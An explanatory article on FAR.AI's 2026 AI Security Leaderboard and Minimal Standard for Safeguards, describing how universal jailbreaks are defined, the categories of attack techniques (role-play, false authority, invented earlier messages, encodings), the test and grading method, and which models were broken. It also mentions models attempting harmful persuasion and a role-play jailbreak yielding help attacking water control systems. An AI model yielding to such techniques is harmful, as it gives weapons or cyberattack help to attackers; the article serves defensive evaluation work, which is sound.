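# FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards: what it requires, why it rests on existing defenses, and who has adopted it

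## What FAR.AI released in July 2026

FAR.AI is a nonprofit research group that began in Berkeley, California, and looks for security weaknesses in advanced AI systems. On July 29, 2026, it published the AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks four leading AI models by how well they resist attempts to misuse them, and the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, which sets a minimum bar it wants every such model to meet. Both concern the most serious kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons, and cyberattacks.

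Developers had already published figures on their own safeguards, but they usually compared a new model with their own previous one, as FAR.AI complained in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A government buyer could learn that this year's version was harder to misuse than last year's, but not how either compared with a rival's product. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive, complained more broadly in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the field puts enormous effort into measuring what models can do and next to none into measuring whether their safeguards hold.

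The comparison between rivals matters because an attacker refused by one model can open an account with another company and ask again, so the public's protection depends heavily on the weakest of the capable models. FAR.AI acknowledges that some attackers will give up or attract enough attention to get caught. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the release, points to reports that lone attackers have used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, that a terrorist group has used them in its operations, and that state hackers have used them in cyberattacks.

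### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A large AI model learns from a lot of text, and some of what it learns would help a person build a weapon. A safeguard is a technical measure that stops the model from giving that help, even to someone trying hard to get it. Some safeguards are part of the model, as when developers train it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs around it. One filter can check the user's message, another can check the model's answer, and a monitor can read the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

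A company that hosts its own model can run all of these at once, because customers reach the model only through the company's servers. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the outer layers. The first leaderboard covers only hosted models. FAR.AI also tests open-weight models, and Gleave says it has never needed more than a few hours to break one. It left them out of the first version while it works out what a fair standard for them would be.

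A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a theatre puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it never to reveal how the current murder mystery ends. When a visitor asks for the murderer's name, the chatbot politely refuses. But when another visitor asks for a school quiz about the play with an answer key, the key names the murderer. The second visitor got past the safeguard by making a kind of request the theatre had not thought of, without breaking into its computers.

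A universal jailbreak is a reusable prompt template into which an attacker can insert one forbidden request after another. FAR.AI calls it a "reusable key". FAR.AI's tests use 72 harmful requests in each risk domain, such as biology or cyber, and a template counts as universal in that domain if it gets real help on at least 75% of them (54 requests). The announcement gives the threshold as "more than three quarters", which would exclude a template that succeeds on exactly 54.

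"Universal" refers to the range of requests within a domain, so a template can count as universal against one model in one domain even if it fails everywhere else. Gleave keeps the domains separate because they correspond to different kinds of attacker, since the people who write ransomware are rarely the people who build bombs. The focus on universal jailbreaks also makes sense because someone with a long project will have many questions and will not want to find a new jailbreak for each one. However, FAR.AI's count excludes jailbreaks that work on only one request, even if that request is the one an attacker needs.

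*AI 공격해 더 안전하게 만든다…프런티어 모델 시험하는 FAR.AI* (정, 2026), a profile in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, describes an ordinary, one-off jailbreak that FAR.AI's staff demonstrated to journalists at the group's Singapore office. A model refused to explain how to attack the industrial control systems of a city's water and sewer network, but began to help after a short role-play instruction was added. Attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points before somebody else does is called red-teaming, and it is a large part of FAR.AI's work.

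### The leaderboard, the standard and the technical report

FAR.AI announced three things together on July 29:

- **The AI Security Leaderboard**, a website that ranks models from least to most secure. Its main measure is a dollar figure, FAR.AI's estimate of what an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. FAR.AI says it will add new models as they come out.
- **The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0.** The announcement describes it as "built entirely from defenses" that other developers already run, although strictly speaking the standard lists attacks that a model should withstand and the defenses appear in a separate set of recommendations.
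- **The technical report**, by Timm, Struppek and 13 colleagues, which contains the definition of the standard, the test method, the results and the recommendations. A version went up on the preprint server arXiv on August 5.

The public version of the technical report leaves out details of the jailbreaks that worked. FAR.AI offers the full version on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. It sent the full version to frontier companies before publication so they could correct factual errors and start on fixes.

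The four models on the leaderboard at launch were Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It found hundreds each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and estimated that finding one costs less than $300.

In the week of June 29, FAR.AI tested the latest versions open to the public at the time, which were Grok 4.3 from SpaceXAI, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the week of July 13, it tested newer flagships from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which had become available by then. The launch ranking therefore compares a Gemini result from around the start of July with mid-July results for the other three companies. The gap is small, but a company can tighten the filters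 on a hosted model at any time, so each result describes the service as it stood that week.

### FAR.AI's ties to the companies it ranks

FAR.AI calls itself independent and has a fair case for doing so. It is a nonprofit, and none of the funders it thanked in its newsletter for the third quarter of 2025, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, develops frontier models. The newsletter reported that FAR.AI had raised over $30 million and listed four funders: Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. FAR.AI also does a good deal of work for governments. According to its *Research* page, it leads a consortium that is building tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk for the EU AI Office. It announced in another newsletter, *From Discovery to Deployment*, that SaferAI and SecureBio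 are its partners in risk assessment for the European Commission.

But FAR.AI also works with the companies it ranks, testing models for "various frontier model developers" before and after release. The best documented case is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. In pre-release tests, FAR.AI judged its safeguards stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models but still found a way around every safeguard that operated in real time. OpenAI mitigated the problem before releasing the model. In the same newsletter, FAR.AI reported critical weaknesses in the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and said it had worked with Anthropic to reduce the risk. Its documented work with Google concerned a different problem, the models' readiness to try to persuade people of harmful views. After FAR.AI told Google about this, the company made fixes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then made far fewer such attempts.

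Outside testers who work on a model before its release have to accept conditions from its developer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected the terms for GPT-5's outside testers, including FAR.AI, in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The testers worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything from the testing period. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into the system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a new model. Reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) thought that payment from developers limited the independence of outside testing, and they named OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that pay. Neither FAR.AI's newsletter nor its research page gives financial terms for its own engagements.

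The non-disclosure terms probably matter less for the leaderboard than they might seem to. FAR.AI tested released models through the same programming interfaces that customers use. The GPT-5 terms let outside testers publish such work without asking OpenAI first, provided they ran the tests independently. If similar terms still apply, FAR.AI didn't need permission to publish. But a tester under a non-disclosure agreement may know of a weakness it cannot write about, so the public ranking may not reflect everything FAR.AI knows.

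FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in two of the models, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and it is on record as having helped both companies repair their safeguards against weapons misuse. (The fixes at Google concerned persuasion, which the leaderboard does not test.) A better explanation than favouritism is that companies that invite red-teamers in also tend to spend more on safeguards and fix what the red-teamers find. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of repeated improvement. Favouritism seems unlikely because FAR.AI used the same attacks on all four flagships and scored the answers with software, and the gap between none and several hundred universal jailbreaks is too wide for a little leniency to explain. FAR.AI had also announced that it had broken GPT-5's safeguards.

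OpenAI and Anthropic may have had a head start on this test. If FAR.AI showed them some of its favourite techniques in earlier work, they may have patched those techniques, and the leaderboard would partly measure familiarity with FAR.AI's techniques. The effect is probably modest, because FAR.AI developed only a few techniques itself and took most from published papers, code repositories and online forums, where Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI could also have found them. Still, the possibility is a reason for a second group with different methods and clients to repeat the comparison.

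Gleave's experience with developers also helps explain why FAR.AI went public. It had been reporting jailbreaks to companies privately, and their reactions varied widely. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one developer answered a report of a severe universal jailbreak with "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as a top-priority emergency. The company alone decides how to respond to a private report, but a public ranking with a stated minimum at least lets customers and governments see what it decided.

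### Three questions about the standard

The Minimal Standard lists common jailbreak techniques and ways to combine them. It requires that no known or easily found combination can reliably get a model to give usable help with CBRNE weapons or cyberattacks.

Timm and colleagues base the standard on existing practice because they think determining the right level of security is complex and requires deep risk modelling. They consider it much simpler to ask every developer for protection that its competitors already provide.

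Has any developer adopted it? As of early December 2026 there is no public record of one doing so.

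## What the standard requires a model to withstand

Timm and colleagues state the requirement in one sentence of the technical report: developers should deploy "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" good enough that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of the listed jailbreaks can "reliably elicit operational compliance" on CBRNE or cyber requests. Operational compliance means giving an answer specific enough for someone to use for the harmful purpose. A general explanation of why nerve agents are dangerous does not count.

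The list has 67 jailbreak techniques, plus methods for combining them. Version 1.0 does not cover other jailbreak techniques, misuse outside CBRNE and cyber, or failures that involve no misuse.

### A list of attacks, with defenses as the justification

The standard is a list of attacks that a model must withstand, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* called it "built entirely from defenses". FAR.AI thinks developers can meet the standard because it believes that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that some developer already runs a defense against each class.

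Whether a standard lists attacks or defenses matters to anyone who has to comply, because it changes how compliance is checked. An inspector can use a tape measure to check a building code that requires a fire door to be solid timber of a certain thickness, but has to have a door burned to check one that requires it to hold back a fire for 30 minutes. The Minimal Standard works mostly like the 30-minute rule. Its wording begins with deploying safeguards, but they are adequate only if the attacks fail.

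A developer may therefore meet the standard by any means it likes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers that monitor the model and can stop an answer partway, scans certain conversations in real time, and looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a cyber request to Claude Fable 5, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. That approach counts under a standard based on results, as long as the attacker gets no usable help, whereas a checklist of approved safeguards might well have left it out.

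A company could also pass the standard in less admirable ways. It could refuse every question about chemistry, including a pupil's homework, because the standard doesn't limit how many legitimate requests a model refuses. Or it could close any account that sends thousands of suspicious prompts. (OpenAI lists "account-level signals" among its safeguards for GPT-5.6.) Closing accounts defends against an attacker who is still searching for a jailbreak, but it does little against one who already has a working template.

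Installing the recommended defenses doesn't guarantee a pass, though Timm and colleagues are a little inconsistent about this. They write that developers can meet the standard "simply by implementing best-practice defenses", but later call their recommendations their best current understanding of how a developer "might reach that bar". The second version is right, because a company can filter everything that goes into and comes out of its model and still fail if the filters don't detect a request in an unusual form.

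FAR.AI probably had little choice but to base the standard on results. It tests from outside, so it can see whether an attack worked but cannot inspect what a company runs on its own servers.

### The 67 techniques

FAR.AI calls each technique a primitive and sorts the primitives by the job they do in an attack.

| Category | Number | What it does | Choices when building one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
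| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request, for example inside a story, a role-play or an unfinished document | Exactly one |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds something around the request, such as a persona, a false claim of authority or invented earlier messages | Each one on or off |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image | One or none |
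| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a prepared message after the model's first answer, often to ask for more detail | One or none |

A core strategy can work as an attack by itself, and the other three categories support it. FAR.AI runs and scores variants, which are attacks with every detail specified, down to the encoding or data format. It allows at most one transformation per variant because text transformed several times tends to become unreadable to the model as well.

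The table gives a rough count of the possible attacks. There are 23 core strategies. The 21 augmentations work like light switches, so there are 2^21, or about two million, ways to set them. With "none" as an extra option, there are 18 choices of transformation and 7 of follow-up:

23 × 2^21 × 18 × 7 ≈ 6.1 billion

Timm and colleagues put the number of valid combinations in the hundreds of millions, so their rules about which techniques can go together must exclude most of the raw total. The list is less varied than either number suggests, because almost all of the combinations come from the augmentations, and two variants that differ by a single switch are nearly the same attack.

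Still, there are too many variants for a developer to pass by blocking prompts one at a time. There are also too many to test in full, and FAR.AI tested a sample of 1,500. A sample can show that a working variant exists, but finding none doesn't prove that there is "no instance", as the standard requires.

FAR.AI rewrote most of the techniques it took from public sources before using them. Developers patch prompts that circulate widely, so a prompt copied word for word from a forum will often fail, but the underlying trick can still work in a different form. Suppose the theatre whose chatbot gave away the murderer in a school quiz now blocks requests for quizzes. A visitor might still learn who the murderer is by asking for a crossword about the play, with solutions. Testing rewritten versions shows whether a company has fixed the weakness or only blocked the wording.

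A company could train its filters on the 67 techniques and their combinations, and FAR.AI would welcome that. Timm and colleagues suggest generating millions of prompts that use these techniques to train safeguards, and they argue that weaknesses this easy to find are also easy to patch. The risk is that the filters learn to recognise these techniques and little else. FAR.AI can guard against that by adding techniques in later versions of the standard.

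The tests covered less than the list does. Under the standard, an attack can involve the model's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the user's message, tool results, and any follow-up. In July, FAR.AI sent each variant as one user message, sometimes with prepared follow-ups. A user can paste an invented conversation into a message, but that text doesn't reach the model as a genuine tool result, so attacks that depend on tools may have gone largely untested. FAR.AI also did not test models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. That is a serious gap for cyberattacks, because breaking into a network takes many steps.

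### Static and dynamic attacks

Every technique on the list is static, meaning the attacker prepares the whole attack in advance and does not change it in response to the model's answers. In a dynamic attack, the attacker uses the model's answers to adjust the attack and try again.

Timm and colleagues classify two borderline cases between static and dynamic attacks. An attack that uses another AI model to rewrite the prompt is still static if that model rewrites it once, without access to the target's reply. If it uses the refusal to try again, the attack becomes dynamic. Follow-up messages also count as static, because FAR.AI wrote them beforehand and sends the same text whatever the target replies.

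FAR.AI's own search counts as static, though it is harder to classify. It tries many variants on a live model and keeps the ones that work, much as an adaptive attack would, but FAR.AI listed the variants beforehand and never changed one in response to a result. A real attacker who noticed that role-play was working and tried more of it would count as adaptive without doing anything more sophisticated. The definition is clear enough for running a test, but it doesn't separate easy attacks from hard ones.

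The standard also deals poorly with dynamic searches that produce a static attack, meaning a fixed piece of text that works on many requests. FAR.AI leaves these out because the search takes a lot of resources, but only the first attacker has to run it. If that attacker posts the text on a forum, everybody else can copy it.

FAR.AI leaves out dynamic attacks in general mainly because of their cost. Each one needs its own search against the live model, which is practical for a handful of prompts but not for a large sweep across several models. Lack of expertise is not the reason, since one of the three dynamic methods that Timm and colleagues name as examples comes from a paper that Gleave co-wrote.

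But this reason concerns the tester's budget, and an attacker needs only one working jailbreak, not a large sweep. Timm and colleagues accept that dynamic methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to fail. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) similarly reports that most of the attacks that still succeed are adaptive, while fixed disguises almost never work.

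OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows that the two kinds of test can give very different results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute found one that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had given them, including in long agentic tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* reports that this took them six hours. FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system, because OpenAI produced a patch, which the institute could not verify. The successor, GPT-5.6, may also be vulnerable. The security vendor Penligent writes that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before its release.

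A better defense of the omission than cost is that FAR.AI wants the minimum to reflect what developers already achieve. Some developers already test against dynamic attacks. OpenAI uses simulated attackers that "probe, adapt, and escalate" during a conversation, and it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. But testing against an attack doesn't mean a model can withstand it, and OpenAI says it is still strengthening its protection against adaptive attacks. If no company can yet reliably stop a skilled attacker who adapts, requiring developers to do so would go beyond existing practice.

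The omission is defensible, but it means that "minimal" describes the strength of the attacker the standard assumes. Failure is hard to excuse because the attacks were documented before the test began. An expert who spends a day attacking a model that passes may still break its safeguards. A government buyer would therefore be mistaken to read "meets the Minimal Standard" as "safe enough to deploy", and FAR.AI itself says that meeting the standard does not guarantee a secure model.

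### "Reasonable", "readily discoverable" and "reliably"

It is unclear whether a company meets the standard if it installs every defense its rivals use and one listed combination of attacks still works. The word "reasonable" suggests that it does, because a company can take reasonable care and still have a failure. The rest of the sentence suggests that it doesn't, because the attack got through. Timm and colleagues lean towards the stricter reading, since they describe a failure as one that better engineering could have prevented. Their best evidence is that they found no universal jailbreak in two of the four launch models.

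The word "reasonable" doesn't affect FAR.AI's own test, which only measures whether attacks work, but it would matter if someone copied the sentence into a contract. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public purchasing, and a supplier accused of falling short would have reason to argue about what was reasonable. "State-of-the-art" would also cause problems because it normally means the best available, which is an odd requirement for a minimum standard.

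"Known" could mean known to the company or known to anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. A jailbreak can therefore circulate on a forum without the company knowing about it. On a plain reading of the standard, the company still fails. This is hard on the company, but it is probably the right rule for protecting the public.

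"Readily discoverable" is the vaguest phrase in the standard. Timm and colleagues explain that models should largely withstand attacks that someone can find by cheap, automated means. FAR.AI adds in its announcement that a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching the web. An attacker would still have to adapt and combine them and check whether the answers are useful, and FAR.AI has software for this that most attackers lack.

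Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks treats this as a matter of degree. One of its four factors is discoverability. A technique gets the full score if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Six hours of expert work, as with GPT-5.5, would presumably score somewhere in between. The Minimal Standard has no intermediate scores, so somebody has to decide whether six hours counts as "readily", and FAR.AI hasn't said where it would draw the line.

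In FAR.AI's test, which has a 75% threshold, "reliably" means that a jailbreak works on many different requests, not that it works repeatedly on the same one. A jailbreak that obtains a single crucial recipe every time therefore does not count. Breadth is also one of the factors in Anthropic's scale, but Anthropic can raise the final rating if a particular output is dangerous enough, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

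For now, FAR.AI's test defines what these words mean. That works while FAR.AI is the only group applying the standard, but a second group could read the same sentence and reach a different verdict. That group would also need the full report, because the public version describes the primitives by category, with some examples, and its charts identify individual techniques only by number. An outsider with a new jailbreak may not be able to tell whether it is on the list.

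### Later versions

FAR.AI calls the techniques in version 1.0 a "base set" and promises to revise the standard as attacks and defenses develop. It has not given a timetable or said who will decide what goes in, and as of early December 2026 it has published only version 1.0. Dynamic attacks are the most obvious candidate for a later version, since Timm and colleagues say they have only deferred them. They also plan for the leaderboard to better reflect how capable a jailbroken model still is. They currently check that a harmful answer is specific and relevant, but not that it is correct.

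FAR.AI says it will "continue to raise the Standard", but it is less clear what would lead it to do so. If the Standard depends on defenses already in use, FAR.AI can add a new kind of attack only after some developer has learned to stop it. In the meantime, models could become more dangerous while the requirements stay the same. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research group GovAI, describes the same gap across the whole field, which has no agreed way to decide how safeguards should strengthen as models become more capable.

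Because the standard can be revised, a claim to meet it needs a version number. A model that passes version 1.0 could fail version 2.0 without having changed.

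## How a model is tested and what counts as failing

FAR.AI tests a model by searching for universal jailbreaks. The Minimal Standard doesn't specify how many a model may have, so on a strict reading, one is enough to fail.

### The 360 harmful requests

FAR.AI uses two sets of 180 requests. The first, DeepHarm, contains technical requests that are dangerous because of the information they ask for, although they don't mention a harmful purpose. The second, Propensity, contains less technical requests that make the harmful purpose plain. If the subject were burglary, a DeepHarm request might ask how to open a certain model of safe without leaving marks, and a Propensity request might ask how to rob a jeweller. (A locksmith could have a good reason to ask the first question, and FAR.AI tried to weed out requests with that kind of innocent use.)

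Each set has 36 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. FAR.AI merged radiological and nuclear threats because they overlap so much.

To write DeepHarm, FAR.AI divided each domain into six subdomains and had a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, produce 15 candidate requests for each subdomain, or 450 in all. The same model then removed innocent framing, stated intent and filler from the requests. Three other open-weight models rated the results, because proprietary models often refused to. FAR.AI's staff chose six requests per subdomain, and two outside experts rated each one on whether it made scientific sense, whether its harm went beyond that of ordinary dual-use information, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, and whether someone could reword it innocently without changing what it asked for.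 FAR.AI revised the requests that fell short.

The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedure can be used in a factory or to make a weapon. Timm and colleagues address this partly with two checks on the four launch models. They asked each model whether each request was harmful, and 1,439 of the 1,440 answers were yes, counting a blocked question as a yes. They also sent every request ten times without any jailbreak. Only 17 of the 1,440 model-request pairs produced real help in any of the ten attempts. All 17 involved requests from DeepHarm, and 15 involved Grok 4.5.

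The second check is more useful because it shows that an attack has to overcome something to get an answer. The first can't resolve the experts' disagreement, since a cautious model may also label a legitimate chemistry question harmful.

FAR.AI built Propensity from a dataset in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which Gleave co-wrote. The toolkit measures how much more dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards. Its dataset covered chemistry, biology and cyber, so FAR.AI had DeepSeek write similar requests for the other two domains. No outside experts reviewed Propensity, but this matters less than it otherwise would because the purpose of each request is explicit.

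Using both sets makes the test stricter, because a template that succeeded on all 36 requests from one set would still need 18 from the other to reach the 54 required for a universal jailbreak. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the Propensity set was barely harder for an attacker once a jailbreak was in place, even though its requests state the user's intent. He suggested that developers may not bother to harden models against stated intent, since an attacker can leave it out.

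All 360 test requests are harmful. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also includes harmless requests and scores models higher for answering them.

### From 1,500 attacks to a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI assembled 1,000 of its attack variants at random and had one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. Both pools cover the 23 core strategies roughly evenly, so the red-teamer could not build all 500 around one favourite strategy. Everything else in the first pool was random, whereas the red-teamer chose additions that tend to work in practice.

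The random pool gives a fair estimate of how common working attacks are among the possible combinations, and FAR.AI bases its cost estimates on it. The expert pool shows how much more an experienced attacker might find, but one person chose its 500 combinations, and another red-teamer could have chosen better or worse ones.

Running every variant on every request against four models would take 2.16 million attempts. FAR.AI saves most of that by dropping weak variants early:

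| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | The full set of 72 | 54 (75%) |

Each stage draws half its requests from DeepHarm and half from Propensity. FAR.AI decides which variants to keep separately for each model and domain, so it can drop a variant in biology but keep it in cyber. Stage 1 alone takes 240,000 attempts (1,500 variants × 40 requests × 4 models).

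The stage 1 threshold is low enough that few effective variants should be lost, even though each is tested on only eight requests. A variant that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of the eight. A variant that succeeds only 20% of the time has about a 6% chance, and if it does pass, stage 2 will almost certainly eliminate it.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that FAR.AI tested the models "under identical conditions", which is nearly true. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning setting in stage 1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 ran at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference disadvantaged the two models that performed best. The limits on answer length also differed. Gemini had the shortest, but FAR.AI saw possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

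A variant that succeeds on 53 of the 72 requests doesn't count, even though it would be very useful to an attacker. Other testers avoid such a sharp cutoff. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, that chance was 6.2% in biology. Such a figure is better for tracking gradual improvement, but a buyer can't learn from it whether an attacker can get one template that keeps working.

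FAR.AI's count also treats all universal jailbreaks as equal, whatever damage the answers could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how broad they are and how easy they are to use, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

### How the software grades an answer

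Researchers used to count a jailbreak as successful if the model began its answer with something like "Sure, I can help". This test no longer works, because developers now train models to give the harmless part of an answer instead of refusing. In Gleave's example, a model asked how to build explosives responds with a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and some safety advice, which sounds helpful but is of no use to a bomber.

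FAR.AI therefore has GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, grade each answer three times, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Grader | What it measures | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | How fully the answer helps with the harmful request | 0.75 |
| Relevance | Whether it addresses what the attacker asked for | 0.75 |
| Rubric | The share of listed harmful details it contains | 0.5 |

An answer has to pass all three. If it is compliant and on topic but contains only four of ten listed details, FAR.AI records a failed attack. The rubric threshold is lower because the lists are broad, and an answer can be dangerous without covering everything on them.

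To write the rubrics, FAR.AI collected ten answers to each request from its jailbroken DeepSeek model, threw out the unhelpful ones and extracted the key information from the rest. This is quick, but each rubric then describes how DeepSeek would do the task, so a better model that used another method might lose marks.

The graders don't check accuracy, so they could count an attack as successful even if jailbreaking had made the model too inaccurate to help the attacker. Gleave described work at ETH Zurich in which researchers trained models to refuse maths questions and then jailbroke them, which cut accuracy by up to 92%. More recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer frontier models. Gleave concludes that nobody should rely on such a loss for safety. That seems right, but FAR.AI still can't say how many of its successful attacks would have given an attacker working instructions.

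Checking accuracy properly would require realistic dangerous questions paired with expert answers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reported that, as far as its authors knew, no such benchmark existed, and warned that publishing one could be a security risk.

### How often the graders are wrong

Five members of FAR.AI's red team read 600 answers and judged for themselves which were real jailbreaks. They were experts in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology, so they judged whether an answer was specific and looked usable, not whether it was true. The grading software agreed with the final human labels on 89.0% of the answers. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks (8 of 354) and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks (58 of 246).

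Two people independently labeled a fifth of the sample, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. FAR.AI's published counts imply a kappa of about 0.71 between the software and the first round of human labels, so the software matched those labels somewhat less well than a second person would have.

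The 89.0% agreement rate is slightly inflated. FAR.AI rechecked only the 84 answers on which the software and the first human label disagreed, so the recheck could only raise agreement. Reviewers, who weren't shown either verdict, changed 18 labels, which raised the rate from 86.0%.

Other research gives reasons to doubt automated graders. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several of them with 6,642 human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on answers produced by attacks. Many attacks looked successful because the graders mistook harmless answers for harmful ones. That study used older graders, and its human labels covered only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which made the task harder than FAR.AI's.

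FAR.AI's graders mostly err in the other direction, by missing real successes. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, similarly found that a GPT-based grader raised far fewer false alarms than a rival but agreed less with people overall. For FAR.AI's purpose, missing a success is better than counting a false one. If the software wrongly passed 2.3% of harmless answers at random, a useless template would get one or two false successes out of 72, far below the 54 it needs. A template could still fool the graders if it made a model produce the same kind of convincing nonsense every time, but it would have to fool all three.

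The misses are a bigger problem. Imagine a perfect attack, one that gets real help on all 72 requests. If the graders missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks evenly, they would give it about 76%, or 55 successes, which is barely enough. In some domains it would fail:

| Domain | Real jailbreaks missed | Score of a perfect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 33.3% | 67% |
| Explosives | 26.9% | 73% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 77% |
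| Chemical | 19.0% | 81% |
| Cyber | 11.4% | 89% |

FAR.AI recorded universal jailbreaks in biology, ten of them against Grok 4.3 with expert guidance. On these figures, no attack there could count as universal if the graders' misses were spread evenly, so they evidently aren't. The graders may recognise nearly every answer a good template produces because those answers are full and plain, and miss more from a weaker template, whose vague answers even people find hard to classify.

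The miss rates are also rough. The biology figure comes from 60 real jailbreaks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 46%. The overall rate also depends on how FAR.AI chose the sample. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it picked about equal numbers of answers the graders had passed and answers they had rejected. People judged 58 of the 206 rejected answers (28%) to be real jailbreaks. If the graders reject most answers in the full test, as seems likely, they may miss more than 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

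FAR.AI has probably undercounted universal jailbreaks, and a count of zero deserves more caution in biology than in cyber. Timm and colleagues argue that the missed jailbreaks don't affect the comparison between models, because misses occurred at similar rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%).

That argument doesn't cover the best-defended models. FAR.AI's sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the final labels contained no jailbreaks among them that the software could have missed. The first labels had five for GPT-5.5, but the graders had rejected all five and the reviewers agreed with them. The absence of jailbreaks is reassuring. By the statistical "rule of three", if none of *n* random cases shows something, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 1.5%. But a single working template among 1,500 would be unlikely to show up in a sample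 of that size, and both models are older than the ones at the top of the leaderboard.

### What the cost to jailbreak measures

FAR.AI turns its results into a dollar figure by imagining an attacker who has its software and a limited budget. The attacker picks a variant at random and tries it on eight requests. If it fails on more than half, the attacker moves on to another. If it survives, the attacker confirms it on a larger sample, and stops as soon as one variant passes at 75%. The expected bill is roughly:

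cost = price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

Suppose, for illustration, that each request costs 2 cents and one candidate in ten survives the first eight requests. Confirming a survivor takes another 95 requests, for a total of 103, so the average candidate needs 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the attacker will test about 50 candidates, which costs $0.02 × 50 × 17.5 = $17.50.

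FAR.AI then raises the cost estimate if the successful variants resemble each other. The overlap between two variants is the number of techniques they share divided by the number of different techniques in the pair, ignoring any that every variant uses. Two variants that share three techniques out of five have an overlap of 0.6. If ten equally good variants all overlap by that much, they count as only about 1.6 separate jailbreaks, and FAR.AI multiplies the cost by 6.4. In the example, the estimate would rise from $17.50 to $112.

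Timm and colleagues justify this adjustment by saying that ten versions of one trick reveal one weakness, while ten different tricks reveal ten. That is a good reason to consider a model less secure if ten different tricks break it, but a weaker reason to assume that attacking the other model takes more effort. Someone trying variants at random will find one of ten working ones just as soon whether or not they are alike. The adjustment probably makes weak models look somewhat harder to break than they are.

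Timm and colleagues call the dollar cost of jailbreaking a model "a direct measure of safeguard strength", but it also depends on what the company charges per attempt. If a company halved its prices and changed nothing else, its model would cost half as much to jailbreak and look half as secure.

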